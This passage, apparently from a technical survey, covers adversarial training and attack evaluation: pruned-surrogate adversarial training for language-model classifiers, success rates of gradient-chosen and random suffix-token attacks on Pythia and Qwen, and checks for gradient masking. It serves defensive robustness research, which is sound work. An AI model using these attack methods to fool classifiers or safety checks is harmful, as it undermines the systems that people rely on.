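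Tramèr and colleagues addressed this by taking some of the training attacks from other models with fixed weights, so the model in training can't weaken those attacks by changing its own gradient. For Inception ResNet v2, this reduced the worst error under transfer attacks from 34.5% to 27.0%. It did not protect the models against multi-step attacks that used the models' own gradients. In *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training*, Vivek and Babu (2020) keep the one-step attack, which takes little compute, and add penalties based on properties that distinguish robust models from those with masked gradients. They report results on par with multi-step training.

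Computation is an even greater problem for language models. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers built on language models for tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. Their inner attack changes the model's internal activations instead of the words. It normally takes about two thirds of the computation with eight PGD steps. They therefore ran it on a pruned surrogate, a copy of the model without some of its neurons, and used the resulting changes to train the full model.

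They keep the neurons that matter most to the loss. Each neuron's score is the sum, over a sample of texts, of

| a × ∂L/∂a |

where a is the neuron's activation. A neuron scores highly if it is active and the loss is sensitive to it.

Their theorem bounds how much strength the attack loses through pruning. Let G be the gain in the full model's loss from a PGD step in the full model's direction, minus the gain from a step in the surrogate's direction. Over K steps of size η, with high probability,

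ΣG ≤ C η ΣM + smaller terms

Here C is a constant, and M is the square root of the summed squares of a × ∂L/∂a over the removed neurons. Removing a random quarter of the neurons removes a quarter of the summed squares on average, so M is typically half what it would be if all the neurons were removed. Removing the lowest-scoring quarter makes M even smaller. But He and colleagues calculate the scores on unaltered texts, whereas the theorem uses the values at each step of the attack, which may rank the neurons differently. The theorem also doesn't establish how robust the trained model will be.

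To measure that, they attacked the full model after training, using gradients to choose ten tokens (words or parts of words) to add to the end of each review. The results are for Pythia-1.4B, a small language model.

| Surrogate used in training | Attack success |
|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 97% |
| Full model | 26% |
| Lowest-scoring 25% of neurons removed | 33% |
| Random 25% removed | 95% |
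| Lowest-scoring 50% removed | 89% |
| Lowest-scoring 75% removed | 95% |

Adversarial training gave almost no protection when the surrogate was poor. Carefully removing a quarter of the neurons reduced computation by about 20% and made the model slightly less robust. Each figure comes from at most 100 texts, so the difference between 26% and 33% could be due to chance. On a spam-detection task, the same pruning reduced attack success from 26% to 8%, but removing half the neurons raised it to 76%.

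One result suggests that the gradient attack understated the remaining risk. On a larger model, Qwen-2.5-3B, endings made of random tokens fooled the defended classifier 38% of the time, while endings made of gradient-chosen tokens fooled it 26% of the time. The random attack tried up to 500 endings per text, and the gradient attack evaluated up to 1,280. He et al. suggest that random endings exploit a bias toward one class that the gradient attack didn't fully reveal.

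### How to check a failed attack

The check that needs the least computation compares the gradient with finite differences. The evaluator measures the output a small distance h on either side of the input, divides the difference by 2h, and compares the result with backpropagation's slope in that direction. A mismatch indicates a programming error or a component without a proper derivative, but a match shows only that the gradient is right very close to the input. For the rippled function x + 0.01 sin(1000x) at x = 0.5, a tiny h gives −7.8, which agrees with backpropagation but is useless to an attack, while h = 0.1 gives about 1.04. Repeating the test at roughly the distance the attack moves therefore catches masking that the usual test misses. If the target's output is flat, as a program's usually is, both slopes are zero and the check doesn't show how to change the input.

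Next, the evaluator can rerun the attack with a random direction in place of the gradient, keeping the budget and number of steps the same. If the random version does equally well, the gradient contributed nothing. For a fuzzer, the evaluator can rank the bytes at random and mutate them in the usual way. This check can't show that a gradient is good, because even a gradient with a similarity of 0.1 easily beats a random direction in high dimensions. The check is also inconclusive when neither version ever succeeds, which happens with a robust target as well as with a broken attack.

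Raising the budget helps separate those cases. If every pixel may change by half its range, an attacker can turn any picture into the same plain gray. A classifier without randomness always gives that gray picture the same answer, so a working attack should cut its accuracy to 10% or less on CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes. If accuracy stays above 10%, the attack is broken. Success at a huge budget doesn't prove that the attack works well at a small one, since a large budget can make up for a very poor gradient. Programs have no equivalent limit to test against, because a program may have no bugs to find. Testers can plant bugs instead, as She and colleagues did, although planted bugs may be easier to reach than real ones.

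Athalye and colleagues recommend looking for several warning signs in attacks with full access to the target, such as one large step working better than many small steps, or a larger budget failing to fool the target more often. The first sign doesn't apply to transfer attacks, because extra steps often overfit to the surrogate.

Another test is to use attacks that don't need the target's gradient, such as Square Attack or transfer from an independently trained model. If they beat the gradient attack, the gradient is at fault, but masking is still possible if they don't, because these attacks can fail too. Against Feature Scattering trained on CIFAR-100, Square Attack left 24.7% accuracy after 5,000 queries, compared with 42.0% for PGD and 1.1% for G-PGA. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, Square Attack left 65.7% and PGD left 25.7%, so the comparison showed no sign of masking.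 Random noise in the target can also defeat a query attack.

A test that relies on a surrogate should report the surrogate's error. If the attack rarely fools even the surrogate, the attack itself may be failing. If it fools the surrogate but not the target, the two models may simply respond differently. The evaluator should measure how closely the surrogate matches the target on both ordinary and altered inputs, and estimate how similar their gradients are if the target returns scores. For a fuzzer, the evaluator should report the network's precision and recall for each edge, compared with guessing. Good results make a failed attack more informative, but a surrogate can closely match the target's outputs and still have the wrong gradients.

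Naseer and colleagues note that the defenses they broke had generally passed Athalye and colleagues' tests, so an evaluator should combine several strong attacks. Athalye and colleagues advise counting an input as robust only if every attack fails on it. For example, if two attacks each fool a classifier on a different half of the pictures, its accuracy is 50% under either attack alone but zero under both.
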